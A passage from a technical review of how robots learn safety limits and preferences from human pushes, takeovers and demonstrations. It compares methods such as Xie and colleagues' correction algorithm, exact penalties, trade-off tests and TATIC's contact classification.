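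The bound grows quickly with the number of unknowns, because each push is only guaranteed to remove 1/r of the space. With 20 unknowns and the same box side and radius as in the worked example, the bound is 1,240 pushes. Xie and colleagues used 20 unknowns in both of their simulation games.

### When no value in the box fits

If the designer chose a box that does not contain the person's limit, Xie and colleagues show that the remaining space shrinks onto the wall of the box. Their proof runs roughly as follows. The values consistent with every push form a convex region that includes the person's true values, which are outside the box. If a point well inside the box were also consistent with every push, so would be a chunk of the space between it and the true values, and part of that chunk would be inside the box. But the pushes shrink the remaining volume towards zero, so there can be no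 such point.

The robot therefore checks its guess after K − 1 corrections. If the guess is within a small distance of a wall, the robot stops and declares misspecification. In the pendulum test, Xie and colleagues set the upper end of the box at 0.8 when one of the true values was 1. The guesses moved steadily towards the wall, and the run stopped after the seventh correction.

This check is useful, but it covers only one kind of misspecification. The proof assumes that some value of θ outside the box describes the person's limit. If the woman objects to how fast the mug passes the laptop and g has no feature for speed, no value of θ describes her limit, so the proof doesn't apply.

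The check also comes late. The ball has to fit inside the box, which limits its radius, so with 20 unknowns the bound is at least 342 pushes. In the studies with people, each trial ended after at most 25 corrections, so the robot could never have reached the check.

### Fifteen people, two games and a watering pot

Xie and colleagues recruited 15 people at Arizona State University, all new to the study, to teach robots three tasks. Two were games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where participants corrected the robot by pressing keys. In one, a drone had to fly through a narrow gate whose size and position it did not know. In the other, a robot arm had to fit its gripper through a narrow slot. Only the third task involved touching a robot. A Franka arm carrying a watering pot had to pour more than 50 grams of water into a small sink as it passed, without knowing exactly where the sink was.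 When a participant took hold of the arm, its joints went slack, and the robot used the resulting shift in the gripper's position and angle as the direction of the correction. The experimenters sealed the nozzle during teaching, then opened it and weighed the water once the participant was satisfied.

| | Drone through gate | Arm through slot | Pouring water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction by | Keyboard | Keyboard | Hand on the arm |
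| Trials per person | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Most corrections allowed | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Success rate | 89.3% | 89.3% | 84.0% |
| Corrections in successful trials | 15.7 | 16.5 | 6.88 |

These are good results for people with a few minutes of practice, but the bound does little to explain them. A trial ended when the participant was satisfied, gave up, or ran out of corrections, and with 20 unknowns the bound did not guarantee success within 25 pushes. The robot did well because it needed to learn only the part of the limit near its own path.

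The drone game shows this. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone always approached on the way up and people mostly corrected it near the top edge. The average learned boundary that Xie and colleagues plotted matched the top edge but not the bottom one. They note that the drone would fail if someone put a target below the gate. Similarly, if the woman with the laptop pushes the arm as it passes on one side, the robot would learn little about the other side.

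### Stray pushes, late pushes and cautious people

The method assumes that people's pushes improve safety on average, that people push before the robot crosses the limit, and that they weigh safety more heavily as the limit gets closer.

Corrections in the wrong direction were the main cause of failure in the studies. Failed drone games usually involved too many of them, and in one game that Xie and colleagues illustrate, a mistaken "up" near the start was enough. The assumption concerns the average of several pushes, but the algorithm as written makes a cut after every push and never restores what it cuts. Suppose the woman's limit is 9 cm and someone bumps the arm towards the laptop when it is 10 cm away. The robot rules out every limit above 8 cm, guesses 4 cm, and next passes at 6 cm, well inside her limit. When she pushes it away, the robot assumes it has not yet crossed her limit and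 rules out everything above 6 cm. Xie and colleagues suggest adding some slack to each cut or filtering out likely mistakes first, but leave both for future work.

It is futile to correct a car after it has crashed, which is the argument given for the second assumption, but a robot can cross a clearance limit for some time before anything breaks. Suppose the woman's limit is 15 cm, but she was looking at her screen and pushed only when the arm was 10 cm from the laptop. The robot rules out every limit of 10 cm or more. However often she pushes after that, its guesses rise through 9, 9.5 and 9.75 without reaching 10, so it never passes more than 12 cm from the laptop. The misspecification check would not catch this, because the guess settles in the middle of the box and not at a wall. She can press the emergency stop, but in the algorithm a stop only restarts the robot from a safe position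 and leaves its estimate of the limit unchanged.

The evidence on when people step in is mixed. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) partly supports the assumption. One author reviewed 100 quadcopter flights and flagged 52 as unsafe, for reasons such as passing too close above a table or flying through a ladder instead of round it. The flags came early enough that the region the robot learned to avoid extended out in front of the obstacles. But this was one person labelling flights, who did not have to physically correct the robot in time.

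An analysis of real takeovers in *Q-OIL* (2026) points the other way. At each moment, it compared the value of the robot's next action with that of the best available action, where value means how well the task can be expected to go from then on. The gap was nearly the same whether or not the person took over. Recent progress did distinguish the takeovers, since people stepped in after it had stalled or gone backwards. *Q-OIL* connects this with earlier evidence that corrections can lag behind what the robot does. When a person takes over because the robot has stalled, the robot may be nowhere near a limit.

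I expect early pushes to do less harm than late ones, and a simulation by Xie and colleagues is consistent with that. They varied how close the pendulum had to get to the limit before the simulated person corrected it. The robot learned the right limit each time, while a baseline made errors when corrections came further from the limit.

The third assumption requires a value for how strongly the person favours safety, and the robot uses its own γ. Suppose the woman is three times as cautious as the robot assumes. She would push at 10 cm even if her limit were only 5, because she wants a margin of up to 6 cm. The robot would still conclude that her limit is at least 8. Xie and colleagues varied γ from 0.01 to 10 and found that the number of corrections hardly changed, but the simulated person always used the same γ as the robot, so the test could not show the effect of a mismatch.

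### Takeovers as signs of a broken limit

Other researchers have treated a takeover more simply, as a sign that the robot has done something unacceptable. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) used both the takeovers and the stretches without one to constrain the learner's value function, its estimate of how well things will go from here. In real and simulated driving tests with a human expert, the learner picked up collision avoidance from scratch with about one minute of expert control. *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), the journal version, argues for this approach on the grounds that demonstrations alone may not cover the situations a learner gets into, and that asking a person to label every situation is a burden.

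A takeover shows that the robot did something wrong, but not what it should have done instead. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work out how much this leaves undetermined. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The rate of interventions is a linear function on that solid, so the policies with the fewest interventions make up one of its faces, which may be as small as a single corner. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, the face is a corner and avoiding interventions is enough to learn the task. If she objects to only one action in one situation, the face is large and contains many policies that avoid interventions without completing the task.

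In one example, a supervisor steps in only when a simulated lunar lander descends too fast near the ground. *RLIF* (2023) describes a method that learns only by avoiding interventions, and a lander trained this way learned to stay away from the ground. An arm that learned only to avoid the woman's pushes could likewise leave the mug in the cabinet.

The tests in *RLIF* did not expose this weakness because their simulated takeovers could happen anywhere in the task, whereas a person guarding a laptop steps in only near the laptop. Some of the takeovers came at random, and the others were likely whenever the expert's action was worth more than the robot's by a set amount.

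Pronovost and colleagues fix the problem by penalising the robot for departing from its starting policy, so that among the policies that avoid interventions, it favours those closest to what it already did. They prove that this never leads to more interventions than the starting policy. In simulation, their method beat the RLIF method most clearly when interventions gave little information about the task and the starting policy was good. It also continued to perform well when the simulated supervisor reacted late, while the RLIF method got worse. But when the starting policy contained no information beyond the interventions, the robot's success rate stayed near 50 per cent. All the supervisors were programs that could only stop the robot. A push gives more information than a stop because it also has a direction.

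The proof also shows that an action that never itself triggers an intervention can still be off the permitted face, if it leads to a state from which an intervention is unavoidable. The same distinction applies to the robot's limits, where a state can be in the constraint set but outside the safe set if a violation is unavoidable from there.

Takeovers can also be modelled without a limit, as in MILE, a model Bıyık describes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*. In MILE, a person takes over when her own action seems better than the robot's by more than the effort of stepping in. In simplified form, the probability of a takeover is Φ(gap − c), where the gap is the difference in value, c is the effort and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is 1 and the effort is 2, she takes over 16 per cent of the time. If the effort is zero, perhaps because her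 hand is already on the arm, the same gap makes her take over 84 per cent of the time. So a takeover that takes no effort may reflect only a mild preference. The robot also learns when she does nothing, because doing nothing suggests that its behaviour was good enough.

### A liking stored as a limit

Xie and colleagues avoid the lander's problem by giving their robot J, which keeps it working towards the goal. But J has to be complete. If the woman cares about something J leaves out, her push cannot change J, so the robot can only record it in g.

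In the pouring study, J covered only reaching the end point with the pot upright and without too much movement, so both the tilt that put water in the sink and the avoidance of spills had to come from the learned constraint. In one trial that Xie and colleagues illustrate, the arm could pour water into the sink after three corrections, but the participant was not satisfied with the height and angle. Two more corrections got the arm to pour the way the participant wanted. Those last two pushes look like preferences, since the water was already going into the sink, but the robot stored them as limits.

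The paper's introduction mixes constraints and preferences in the same way. One reason it gives for learning safety constraints from people is that some diners are comfortable with a serving robot a foot or two away, while others would "prefer" it to keep a little more distance.

Learning limits from demonstrations has the same difficulty. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) starts with expert demonstrations and a reference controller that can do the task but ignores safety. The reference controller serves as J, and the method looks for a constraint that would explain where the expert departs from it. The method trains a classifier to separate the states the expert visited from those the learner visits, uses the classifier to label simulated motions as safe or unsafe, and trains a control barrier function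 on the labels.

In simulation this worked well on simple systems. A car-like robot collided in 1.8 per cent of runs and reached its goal in 97.6 per cent. But on a quadrotor the collision rate was 17.1 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for a barrier function trained on the true labels. The experts were programs that deviated from the reference controller only to stay safe, so every deviation was about safety.

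Yang and Sibai point out that if the expert departs from the reference controller while still within the safe set, the states she skipped become part of the learned constraint. They accurately describe the result as a conservative estimate of the true limit, but it also means that if a person simply likes to swing wide, the robot will treat her habit as a constraint. Some earlier methods they compare against are even stricter, because they don't use the reference controller and treat the edge of the region the expert visited as unsafe. One of these had no collisions on a simple point robot but reached the goal in only 9.8 per cent of runs, compared with 80.6 per cent for Yang and Sibai's method.

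The robot can also mistake a preference for a limit, which is the reverse of the problem with learned weights. Suppose the woman only mildly preferred the wider path, but the robot has settled on a limit of 9 cm. On an ordinary day it passes the laptop at 11 cm, which suits her. When somebody is in a hurry and each extra centimetre is penalised ten times as heavily, it moves in to 9.2 cm and no further. If a stack of books blocks the way beyond 9 cm, the arm stops without delivering the coffee, although she would happily have let it cross the laptop this once. A robot could try to learn the cost function and the constraint together, but then a single push could be evidence about either.

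## Finding out whether a rule can be traded away

A weight and a limit can produce the same path to the centimetre. Let x be the distance, in centimetres, by which the arm's path swings clear of the laptop, so that x = 0 takes the mug straight over it. Each centimetre of detour costs a. Under the preference reading, each centimetre short of 20 also costs w, and the robot minimizes

a·x + w·max(0, 20 − x)

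Below 20 cm, each extra centimetre of clearance adds a penalty of a and removes a penalty of w. If w is larger than a, the total penalty falls until the robot reaches 20 cm and rises beyond that, so the robot passes at exactly 20 cm. Under the constraint reading, the robot considers only paths with at least 20 cm of clearance and takes the shortest, which also passes at 20 cm.

Here are the totals under the preference reading when w is 3:

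| Clearance | Total when a = 1 | Total when a = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm (over the laptop) | 0 + 60 = 60 | 0 + 60 = 60 |
| 10 cm | 10 + 30 = 40 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| 20 cm | 20 + 0 = 20 | 80 + 0 = 80 |
| 30 cm | 30 + 0 = 30 | 120 + 0 = 120 |

When a is 1, the arm carries the mug around the laptop at 20 cm under both readings. When a is 4, perhaps because someone is in a hurry, the arm carries the mug straight over the laptop under the preference reading, but still goes around at 20 cm under the constraint reading.

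Suppose the woman at the table pushed the arm out to 20 cm on a day when a was 1. Her push shows that w is at least 1, but it fits a w of 1.5, a w of 3,000 and an absolute limit equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that no amount of this kind of data can show which explanation is right.

The robot learns little from the push. Suppose that beforehand it gives a limit and a preference a 50 per cent chance each, with w equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If the woman makes no mistakes, the push rules out only the values of w below 1, and the probability of a limit rises to 53 per cent. It stays there even if she makes the same correction a hundred more times while a is still 1.

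Real people make mistakes, and this helps a little. Someone with a mild preference who insists on it 73 per cent of the time will insist five times in a row only 21 per cent of the time. Repetition can therefore separate a mild preference from a strong one, but it can't separate a strong preference from a constraint.

The two readings match exactly because the penalty starts abruptly at 20 cm. If the penalty were w(20 − x)² instead, the best path would fall short of 20 cm by a/(2w). When a is 1 and w is 3, that is 1.7 mm, and nobody pushes an arm precisely enough to show so small a difference.

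### When a penalty acts exactly like a limit

The same thing happens with any limit, not just one on distance. Suppose a robot minimizes J subject to the limit g ≤ 0, and we replace the limit with a penalty of w·max(0, g). Breaking the limit by t then adds wt to what the robot minimizes. If breaking it by t can never lower J by more than λt, a robot with w above λ never gains by breaking the limit, so it behaves as if the limit were still there. Optimization textbooks call this an exact penalty.

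The constraint's multiplier, λ, is the rate at which the best achievable cost would fall if somebody loosened the limit slightly. Loosening the mug's limit from 20 cm to 19 cm lowers that cost by a, so λ is a. The two readings agree as long as w exceeds λ. With several limits, the weight on each must exceed that limit's multiplier.

For convex problems, in which costs and limits have no separate dips or gaps, the multiplier also caps the saving per centimetre, however far the robot breaks the limit. Robots often face problems that aren't convex. Suppose a stack of books forces any path more than 5 cm from the laptop to go right round the table, which adds 90 to its cost. With a at 1, loosening the limit from 20 cm to 19 cm still saves only 1, but loosening it to 5 cm saves 105, or 7 per centimetre. A robot with a w of 3 will therefore pass close to the laptop, even though 3 is above the multiplier.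 To keep the robot from breaking the limit in such cases, w has to exceed the largest saving per centimetre that any path offers.

Engineers use such penalties because they make constrained problems easier to solve. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, minimize a cost plus a weight times the amount by which the solution breaks the constraint. They call the choice of weight crucial, because a small weight may let the solution leave the permitted region, while a large one will probably keep it inside. But the equivalence that helps them solve the problem also prevents a robot from working out whether a person meant a constraint or a preference.

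The multiplier also depends on the route, the obstacles and the urgency of the task, none of which the woman controls. A weight that enforced her limit on Monday may be too small on Tuesday, even though her limit hasn't changed.

### Raising the price

A trade-off test separates the readings by making the rule harder to keep and checking whether the person still insists on it. When a is 4, a woman whose w is 3 will let the mug cross, and a woman with a limit won't.

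A single acceptance shows that the rule isn't absolute, if she understood the choice. A refusal is weaker evidence that the rule is absolute. In the invented example, if she still insists when a is 4, the probability of a limit rises from 53 to 63 per cent, and if she insists when a is 8, it reaches 83 per cent. These increases depend on the assumption that w can't exceed 10. If the robot had allowed values of w up to 1,000, her refusal at 8 would have left the probability at just over 50 per cent.

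The robot needs to tell a preference from a limit only where they lead to different actions. If a never goes above 8 in any job the robot will do, a preference with a w of 9 and a limit always lead to the same path. So the test should use the highest value of a that the robot is likely to meet. The robot should store that value with the rule and ask again before a job that exceeds it.

The extra delay has to inconvenience the person. If a designer raises the robot's penalty for time but the woman is in no hurry, she can insist on the wide path without giving anything up, so her insistence is weak evidence of how much she cares. A real test would make her own coffee late or keep a colleague waiting. Even then the robot learns only how w compares with a, so a refusal from somebody who doesn't mind waiting is weaker evidence than the same refusal from somebody with a train to catch.

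The robot can run the test without carrying coffee over a laptop. It can show her both paths on a screen while keeping to the 20 cm path, with the time each would take, and ask which she would want. Carrying an empty mug over the laptop is not a good substitute, because she may object only to the coffee.

Showing paths also lets the robot ask about paths it must not take. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) let a learner try forbidden options in simulation, as long as its final recommendation respects the limit. They compared it with a cautious learner that tried only options it was sure were allowed once it had found an allowed one. The cautious learner needed far more tries on a simple problem with ten options in a row. It got stuck on their other test problems, because finding the edge of a limit usually requires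 trying options on both sides.

In a simulated driving problem with noisy yes-or-no feedback, their best method with a guarantee needed about 100,000 answers. Using narrower confidence intervals than the theory calls for cut that to about 1,000 with no wrong result, but the guarantee no longer held. Even 1,000 questions about a coffee mug is too many to ask a household, so a usable trade-off test has to cover one or two rules at a time and accept some uncertainty.

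### Rules priced in seconds

Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, ran something close to a trade-off test on rules that people had written themselves. They asked 31 people to draw traffic rules for a mobile robot on the map of a simulated factory with a layout based on a real one. Participants could mark one-way and two-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid, and each drew between 10 and 38 rules.

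Each rule has a hidden weight, which is the amount of time the robot would have to save for the user to accept breaking it. The robot scores a path by adding the weights of the rules it breaks to its duration, while roads count as small rewards. Each choice the user makes between paths narrows the range of possible weights. Suppose the path around an avoided area takes 60 seconds and the path through it takes 45. Choosing the path through means the rule's weight is at most 15 seconds, and choosing the path around means it is at least 15.

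Each penalty's weight starts at the time it would take to travel every stretch of the map. No shortcut could save that much time, so by the exact-penalty argument, each rule initially acts as a hard constraint. The weights come down only when a user accepts a path that breaks a rule. The robot can keep working throughout, because the current best path always follows the user's rules or is one the user has approved.

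Participants then made up to 20 choices, each between the current best path and one alternative. They saw how long each path would take and which rules it broke. The program favoured journeys where the alternative would save the most time.

Thirty of the 31 participants accepted an alternative at least once, and on average they accepted 44 per cent of the alternatives offered, though some alternatives only made less use of the preferred roads. Before the choices, the rules made the robot's journeys take 1.81 times as long as without any rules, and afterwards 1.55 times as long. Among the 21 newcomers, people who had written more rules were more likely to accept exceptions, but this was not true of the 10 people who had used the system before. Wilde and colleagues conclude that newcomers did not realize how much their rules would slow the robot down.

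The same is probably true of a push. The woman moves the arm because she sees the mug heading for her laptop, but she can't see what drawbacks the detour will have next week. Her push is firm evidence of what she wants given today's trade-off, but weak evidence of what she would want if the trade-off were different.

The figure of 30 out of 31 doesn't show that nearly everybody's rules are negotiable, because the participants weren't protecting anything that could break. They knew that the robot already avoided obstacles, and the instructions described the rules as a way to guide its behaviour as they preferred. They were also choosing between lines on a map, so their choices couldn't cause a real spill.

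The study also found some problems that a trade-off test for pushes would inherit:

- Four of the 31 users gave answers that no set of weights could explain. That is a minimum, since a user can answer wrongly without contradicting herself. The method treats every answer as certain, so one mistaken "yes" permanently lowers a rule's weight. A robot should probably confirm a "yes" before acting on it, because a mistaken "no" costs only time.
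- Some participants turned down a path because it broke a major rule and a minor one together, although they would have allowed the minor breach alone. Each choice should put one rule at stake.
- Sometimes both paths were bad and the user had to pick the less bad one. A robot that reads this as approval will learn the wrong thing.

Twenty choices weren't always enough to settle the weights. For the final rules, Wilde and colleagues used the largest weights that the user's answers still allowed, so a rule that nobody had tested stayed as strict as it began. This cautious default would suit a rule about a laptop better than taking weights from the middle of the allowed range.

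### Learning from people doing different jobs

A robot can sometimes get the same information without asking, by watching a person do several jobs in which the rule is easier or harder to keep. If she keeps 20 cm from the laptop when the detour is short, when it is long and when she is late, a preference can explain all three only if its weight w is very large. If she goes closer when she is late, the 20 cm was not a limit.

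Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. They assume that each demonstration, a whole motion performed by the person, is the best one available nearby under her costs and limits. Such a motion satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for the best solution under constraints. Two of them matter here:

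∇J + λ∇g = 0 and λg = 0, with λ ≥ 0

The first condition is that the pull of the task balances the push of the limit. The second is that a limit pushes only where the path touches it. For the mug, J is a·x and g is 20 − x, so the first condition gives a − λ = 0. When she keeps to 20 cm even though a shorter path exists, something must be pushing back with strength a.

In this notation, the two readings differ only in that a preference for 20 cm limits λ to at most w, while a constraint sets no such limit. A single demonstration gives one value of λ. Demonstrations with different incentives to break the rule show whether λ keeps rising to match the incentive or stops at some point.

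Chou and colleagues' algorithm looks for every combination of costs and limits that fits all the demonstrations. It marks a place as safe only if all of these combinations make it safe, and as unsafe only if all of them make it unsafe. Otherwise it returns "unsure". Not knowing the person's costs can only make the unsure region larger.

How much larger depends on what the person might want. They tested this with two demonstrations of moving round a box-shaped obstacle. In one version, the robot didn't know two cost weights, and either could be negative. It learned nothing, because the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path as long as possible in an empty room. In the other version, it didn't know 20 cost weights, but all of them penalized longer paths, and it recovered the obstacle exactly. In the laptop example, then, it helps a great deal to be sure that the woman doesn't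 enjoy detours, and knowing exactly how much she dislikes them may matter less.

In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor had 23 unknown limits on its position, angle and speed, and its cost weights could be anywhere from 0.01 to 3. With six demonstrations, the method did better than an earlier method that was given the exact cost, especially at locating the buildings.

In another test, a robot bartender learned its limits from five motions that people had performed in virtual reality. It recovered the edges of the bar, the tilt at which a drink would spill and the space to leave around a customer. The robot was given its cost function, the length of the arm's motion, in advance. Like Xie and colleagues' robot, it had to treat anything the cost function didn't explain as a limit, including the customer's personal space.

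This assumption makes it possible to learn costs and limits together. The quadrotor's cost covered only how it moved, with no term for being near a building. If the cost had included a penalty for being near a building, a large enough weight on that penalty could have explained the same flights without any limit on position.

Gaurav and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether observed behaviour obeys a constraint, maximizes a reward or does both, so they fix the reward and learn a single constraint. Many combinations of rewards and constraints produce the same behaviour, and a robot that learned both would need another reason to favour one combination. They also expect that, given poor demonstrations, their method would find constraints that made those demonstrations look optimal. A robot could learn a rule from a clumsy push in the same way.

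*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) starts from the example of a driver deciding whether to break the speed limit in an emergency, and represents every rule as a penalty. The method starts with a known reward and learns how large a penalty to add for each rule to explain the demonstrations. It then estimates how likely each rule is to be a real constraint by comparing its penalty with the spread of the learned rewards. In the test worlds, each step carried a penalty of at least 4, reaching the goal earned 10, and breaking a rule carried a penalty of 50. No reward there was large enough to make breaking a rule sensible, so the demonstrations could not show whether a rule was absolute or just carried a large penalty.

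These papers use the term "soft constraint" in different ways. For Narcomey and colleagues, it means a condition the user will allow to go unmet. For Glazier and colleagues, it means a rule with a penalty for breaking it. For Gaurav and colleagues, it means a limit that has to hold on average over many runs, so a robot limited to an average of 3 units of energy per trip may use more on a single trip.

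### One limit, many unknown aims

People doing different jobs may want different things but share a limit, and the robot may not know what each of them wants. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to learn the shared limits without learning the rewards. The method describes each demonstration by its total for each feature, such as seconds spent close to another car, and each limit caps a weighted sum of these totals. If two behaviours are both under the cap, any average of them is too, so the method permits every mixture of the demonstrated behaviours and nothing else.

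This is provably the largest set that is certain to be safe, because for any behaviour outside it, some limit fits all the demonstrations but forbids that behaviour. The proof assumes that every demonstration was safe and that the limits are caps on feature totals. A rule against being over the laptop, for example, is not a cap on the mug's position, because paths to the left and right are both fine but the average of the two positions is over the keyboard.

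This method relies on a variety of jobs to test whether people will trade a rule away. If swinging wide were only a preference, someone in a hurry would eventually cut the corner, and that demonstration would enlarge the permitted set. But the method will treat a shared preference as a constraint if nobody in the data was ever in a hurry.

They also prove that a single penalty shared across jobs sometimes can't replace a limit. Suppose the woman will tolerate the mug over her laptop on one trip in ten, on average. Crossing saves 2 points in one job and 5 in another, and the best behaviour under her limit is to cross on one trip in ten in both. A robot with a penalty does this only if crossing and going round score the same, since otherwise it would always cross or never cross. The penalty would therefore have to be 2 for the first job and 5 for the second. Even with the right penalty for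 each job, the robot would score just as well by crossing on every trip.

If she tolerates no crossings, the difficulty is milder. By the exact-penalty argument, a large enough penalty works for any fixed list of jobs, but someone has to choose the penalty before knowing the list.

### What happens when the road changes

Lindner and colleagues (2022) made the clearest comparison of the two ways of storing a rule, using a driving simulator. A car had to hold a target speed while obeying rules such as usually staying in a lane and not getting too close to other cars. They stored the same rules once as a penalty and once as a constraint, then changed the situation in two ways.

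First they changed the goal so that the car had to pull over to the right. The penalized car failed to do so because the penalty that had worked before was now too strong. Then they restored the original goal and put three vehicles across the road. The penalty was now too weak, and the penalized car tried to drive through the vehicles to keep its speed, while the constrained car stopped. The constraint worked in both tests without any adjustment.

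They then tried a range of penalty weights in all three situations and found that each situation needed a different one. Even the smallest weight that kept the car within the rules gave a worse result than the constraint. This is partly because their penalty applies to all rule-breaking, including the amount that the constraint allows. A penalty like the mug's, which starts only at 20 cm, would probably do better with the new goal, but it could still be too small for the blocked road.

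In that comparison, the rules were given. The 2024 experiments by Lindner and colleagues tested learned rules at a simulated junction. The learner saw demonstrations of left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In a separate test, it learned among very cautious drivers and then drove among very aggressive ones. Its learned limits kept the car safe in both tests.

The alternative was to learn rewards and a shared penalty from the same demonstrations. Cars trained this way usually avoided crashing, since crashing lowered their reward anyway, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other vehicles. They broke limits substantially more often when the learned penalty was reused with a new goal, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

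The limit-learner was safe partly because, when the program couldn't find a way to drive within the learned limits, it fell back on a controller that waited before the junction and earned no reward. The learner also needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well, far more than anyone will give a kitchen arm, although a limit on one distance should need many fewer.

The choice of simulated people also matters for both results. The simulated drivers in the 2024 study had limits and the simulated people in Losey and colleagues' experiments had weights, so each method was tested on the kind of person it was built for. The driving results are good evidence that a robot should store a limit as a limit once it knows there is one. They are weaker evidence about how to interpret a single push from a woman whose laptop the arm could avoid with almost no extra effort.

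## Reading force, place and timing

A trade-off test requires a second encounter, or at least a question. Until then, the robot has only the push, which may have lasted about a second. Its sensors recorded how hard the woman at the table pushed, in which direction, where on the arm and how far along the path. Most of the learning methods described so far ignore much of this information. Losey and colleagues use the force only to bend the path, and Xie and colleagues keep only its direction.

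*TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) uses more of it. From a single brief contact, the system works out which of five changes the person wants and makes that change immediately. The five changes don't match the three readings exactly, but they overlap enough to show how much a robot can learn from one push.

### From joint torques to a push

Song and colleagues detect contact from the torque measured at each joint, without a separate force sensor. A model of the arm predicts the torque that each joint needs to hold the arm up, overcome friction and carry out the motion. Any difference between the measured and predicted torque comes from something outside the arm or from an error in the model. For example, a full mug that the model doesn't account for would look like a steady downward push. The system declares a contact when a smoothed total of these differences stays above a threshold for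 several readings in a row.

A push on the forearm loads the shoulder and elbow but not the wrist, because the wrist joints lie beyond the point of contact. So the system finds the joint farthest from the base that shows a clear difference, and places the contact on the link that joint moves. It then searches along the link for the point and the force that best explain the differences. The system assumes one contact at a time, so if the woman steadied the arm with both hands, it would still look for a single push.

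Next, the system describes the force relative to the arm's planned motion, as forwards or backwards along the path, to one side, or up or down. A push against the direction of travel is therefore described the same way whether the arm is crossing the table from the left or from the right.

The force is only one of the inputs. The designer marks out a dome-shaped zone around the task, and the system measures how far the contact point is from the zone's edge and whether the push points straight out of it. The system also measures how well the push lines up with each of two places the arm might go next. The remaining inputs are the planned speed, the contact point on the arm, and a flag that is set when the planner can't choose the next goal. A temporal convolutional network, a neural network that uses only a short stretch of recent readings, takes these inputs and estimates the probability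 of each of the five classes. It also estimates the size of the change, such as how far to bend the path.

### Five classes and three readings

| Class | What the robot changes | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | Bends the next stretch of the path, then rejoins the old one | Preference or one-off correction |
| Yield | Enlarges the zone and plans a path round it | Constraint correction |
| Slow | Keeps the path and lowers the speed | Preference or one-off correction |
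| Stop | Holds still until someone taps the arm repeatedly | One-off correction |
| Switch | Goes to the other of two possible goals | None, since the goal itself has changed |

The last column is this report's interpretation. Song and colleagues sort pushes only by what the robot should do next, and make no claim about constraints and preferences in this sense.

Yield comes closest to a constraint because the robot enlarges the zone and its motion planner then treats the enlarged zone as an obstacle, so the planner won't route through it to save time. The network estimates the radius to add, within a set minimum and maximum. But the push only changes the size of a zone that the designer has already drawn, so it can't create a limit around the laptop if the designer never marked it.

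Guide is harder to classify. The robot shifts the path by the estimated displacement multiplied by 64x³(1 − x)³, where x runs from 0 to 1 along the bent stretch. The multiplier is 1 in the middle and 0 at both ends, so with a displacement of 10 cm, the arm swings out by 10 cm halfway along and 4.2 cm a quarter of the way along, and still arrives where it was going. A larger displacement also bends a longer stretch. Since no weight changes, the method would not make the arm go wide when it carries a mug tomorrow. The woman may have been expressing a lasting preference, but the robot treats her push as a one-off correction.

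### Place is more informative than force

Song and colleagues recorded 500 episodes on a seven-jointed arm, with contacts lasting between 0.53 and 1.98 seconds, and kept 15 per cent of the arm's paths for testing. They scored the network by F1, which combines the share of each class that the network recognises with the share of its labels that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The network averaged 0.904 over the five classes, scoring highest on switch (0.951) and lowest on guide (0.862) and yield (0.879).

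The network often confused guide with yield, because people express both with a sideways push. These two classes matter most for telling constraints from preferences. The network recognised 86.5 per cent of the yield examples. When it misclassifies yield as guide, the robot makes a single detour where the person wanted a larger zone.

Song and colleagues then trained the network with fewer inputs to see which ones mattered:

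| Inputs | F1 for the class | F1 for the choice of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Planned speed, force direction and force strength | 0.583 | 0.524 |
| Adding distance to the edge of the zone | 0.712 | 0.557 |
| Adding the push's direction relative to the zone and the goals | 0.841 | 0.891 |
| Adding the contact point on the arm and the planner's flag | 0.904 | 0.938 |

Adding the distance to the edge of the zone raised the result from 0.583 to 0.712. Song and colleagues suggest that this distance helps separate the sideways pushes, since motion and force alone don't show how near the boundary is. Suppose the woman pushes the arm sideways with 8 newtons for one second as the mug leaves the cabinet, and again as it nears the laptop. The force readings are identical, but only the second push is likely to be about the laptop.

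Force still matters, because the inputs in the third row combine place with the direction of the push, which becomes useful once the robot knows what the push points towards or away from. The effect of the push's strength is less clear, because Song and colleagues didn't remove it separately. They also added the inputs in one fixed order, and another order might have divided the gains differently.

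The labels raise a more serious doubt. Song and colleagues don't report how many people pushed the arm or who decided which class each push belonged to. If they asked people to give yield pushes near the zone, distance to the zone would predict the label regardless of how people push when left alone. The result shows that a network can separate the classes by place, but it is weaker evidence that people's own pushes fall into those classes.

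Information about how a push changed over time also helped the network estimate the direction of guide pushes. The temporal network reached an average cosine similarity of 0.891, where 1 is a perfect match, while a simpler network with the same inputs but without that information reached only 0.641. These scores correspond to errors of roughly 27 and 50 degrees.

Song and colleagues rearranged the workspace and recorded another 250 episodes. With pushes described relative to the planned motion, the F1 score fell only from 0.904 to 0.871. The score of a network that received the same information in fixed room coordinates fell from 0.889 to 0.614. Giving that network extra training examples, shifted and rotated at random, raised its score in the new layouts to 0.753. The advantage of describing pushes relative to the planned motion may be the most useful engineering result in the paper, because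 a kitchen robot will constantly have to work with rearranged tables.

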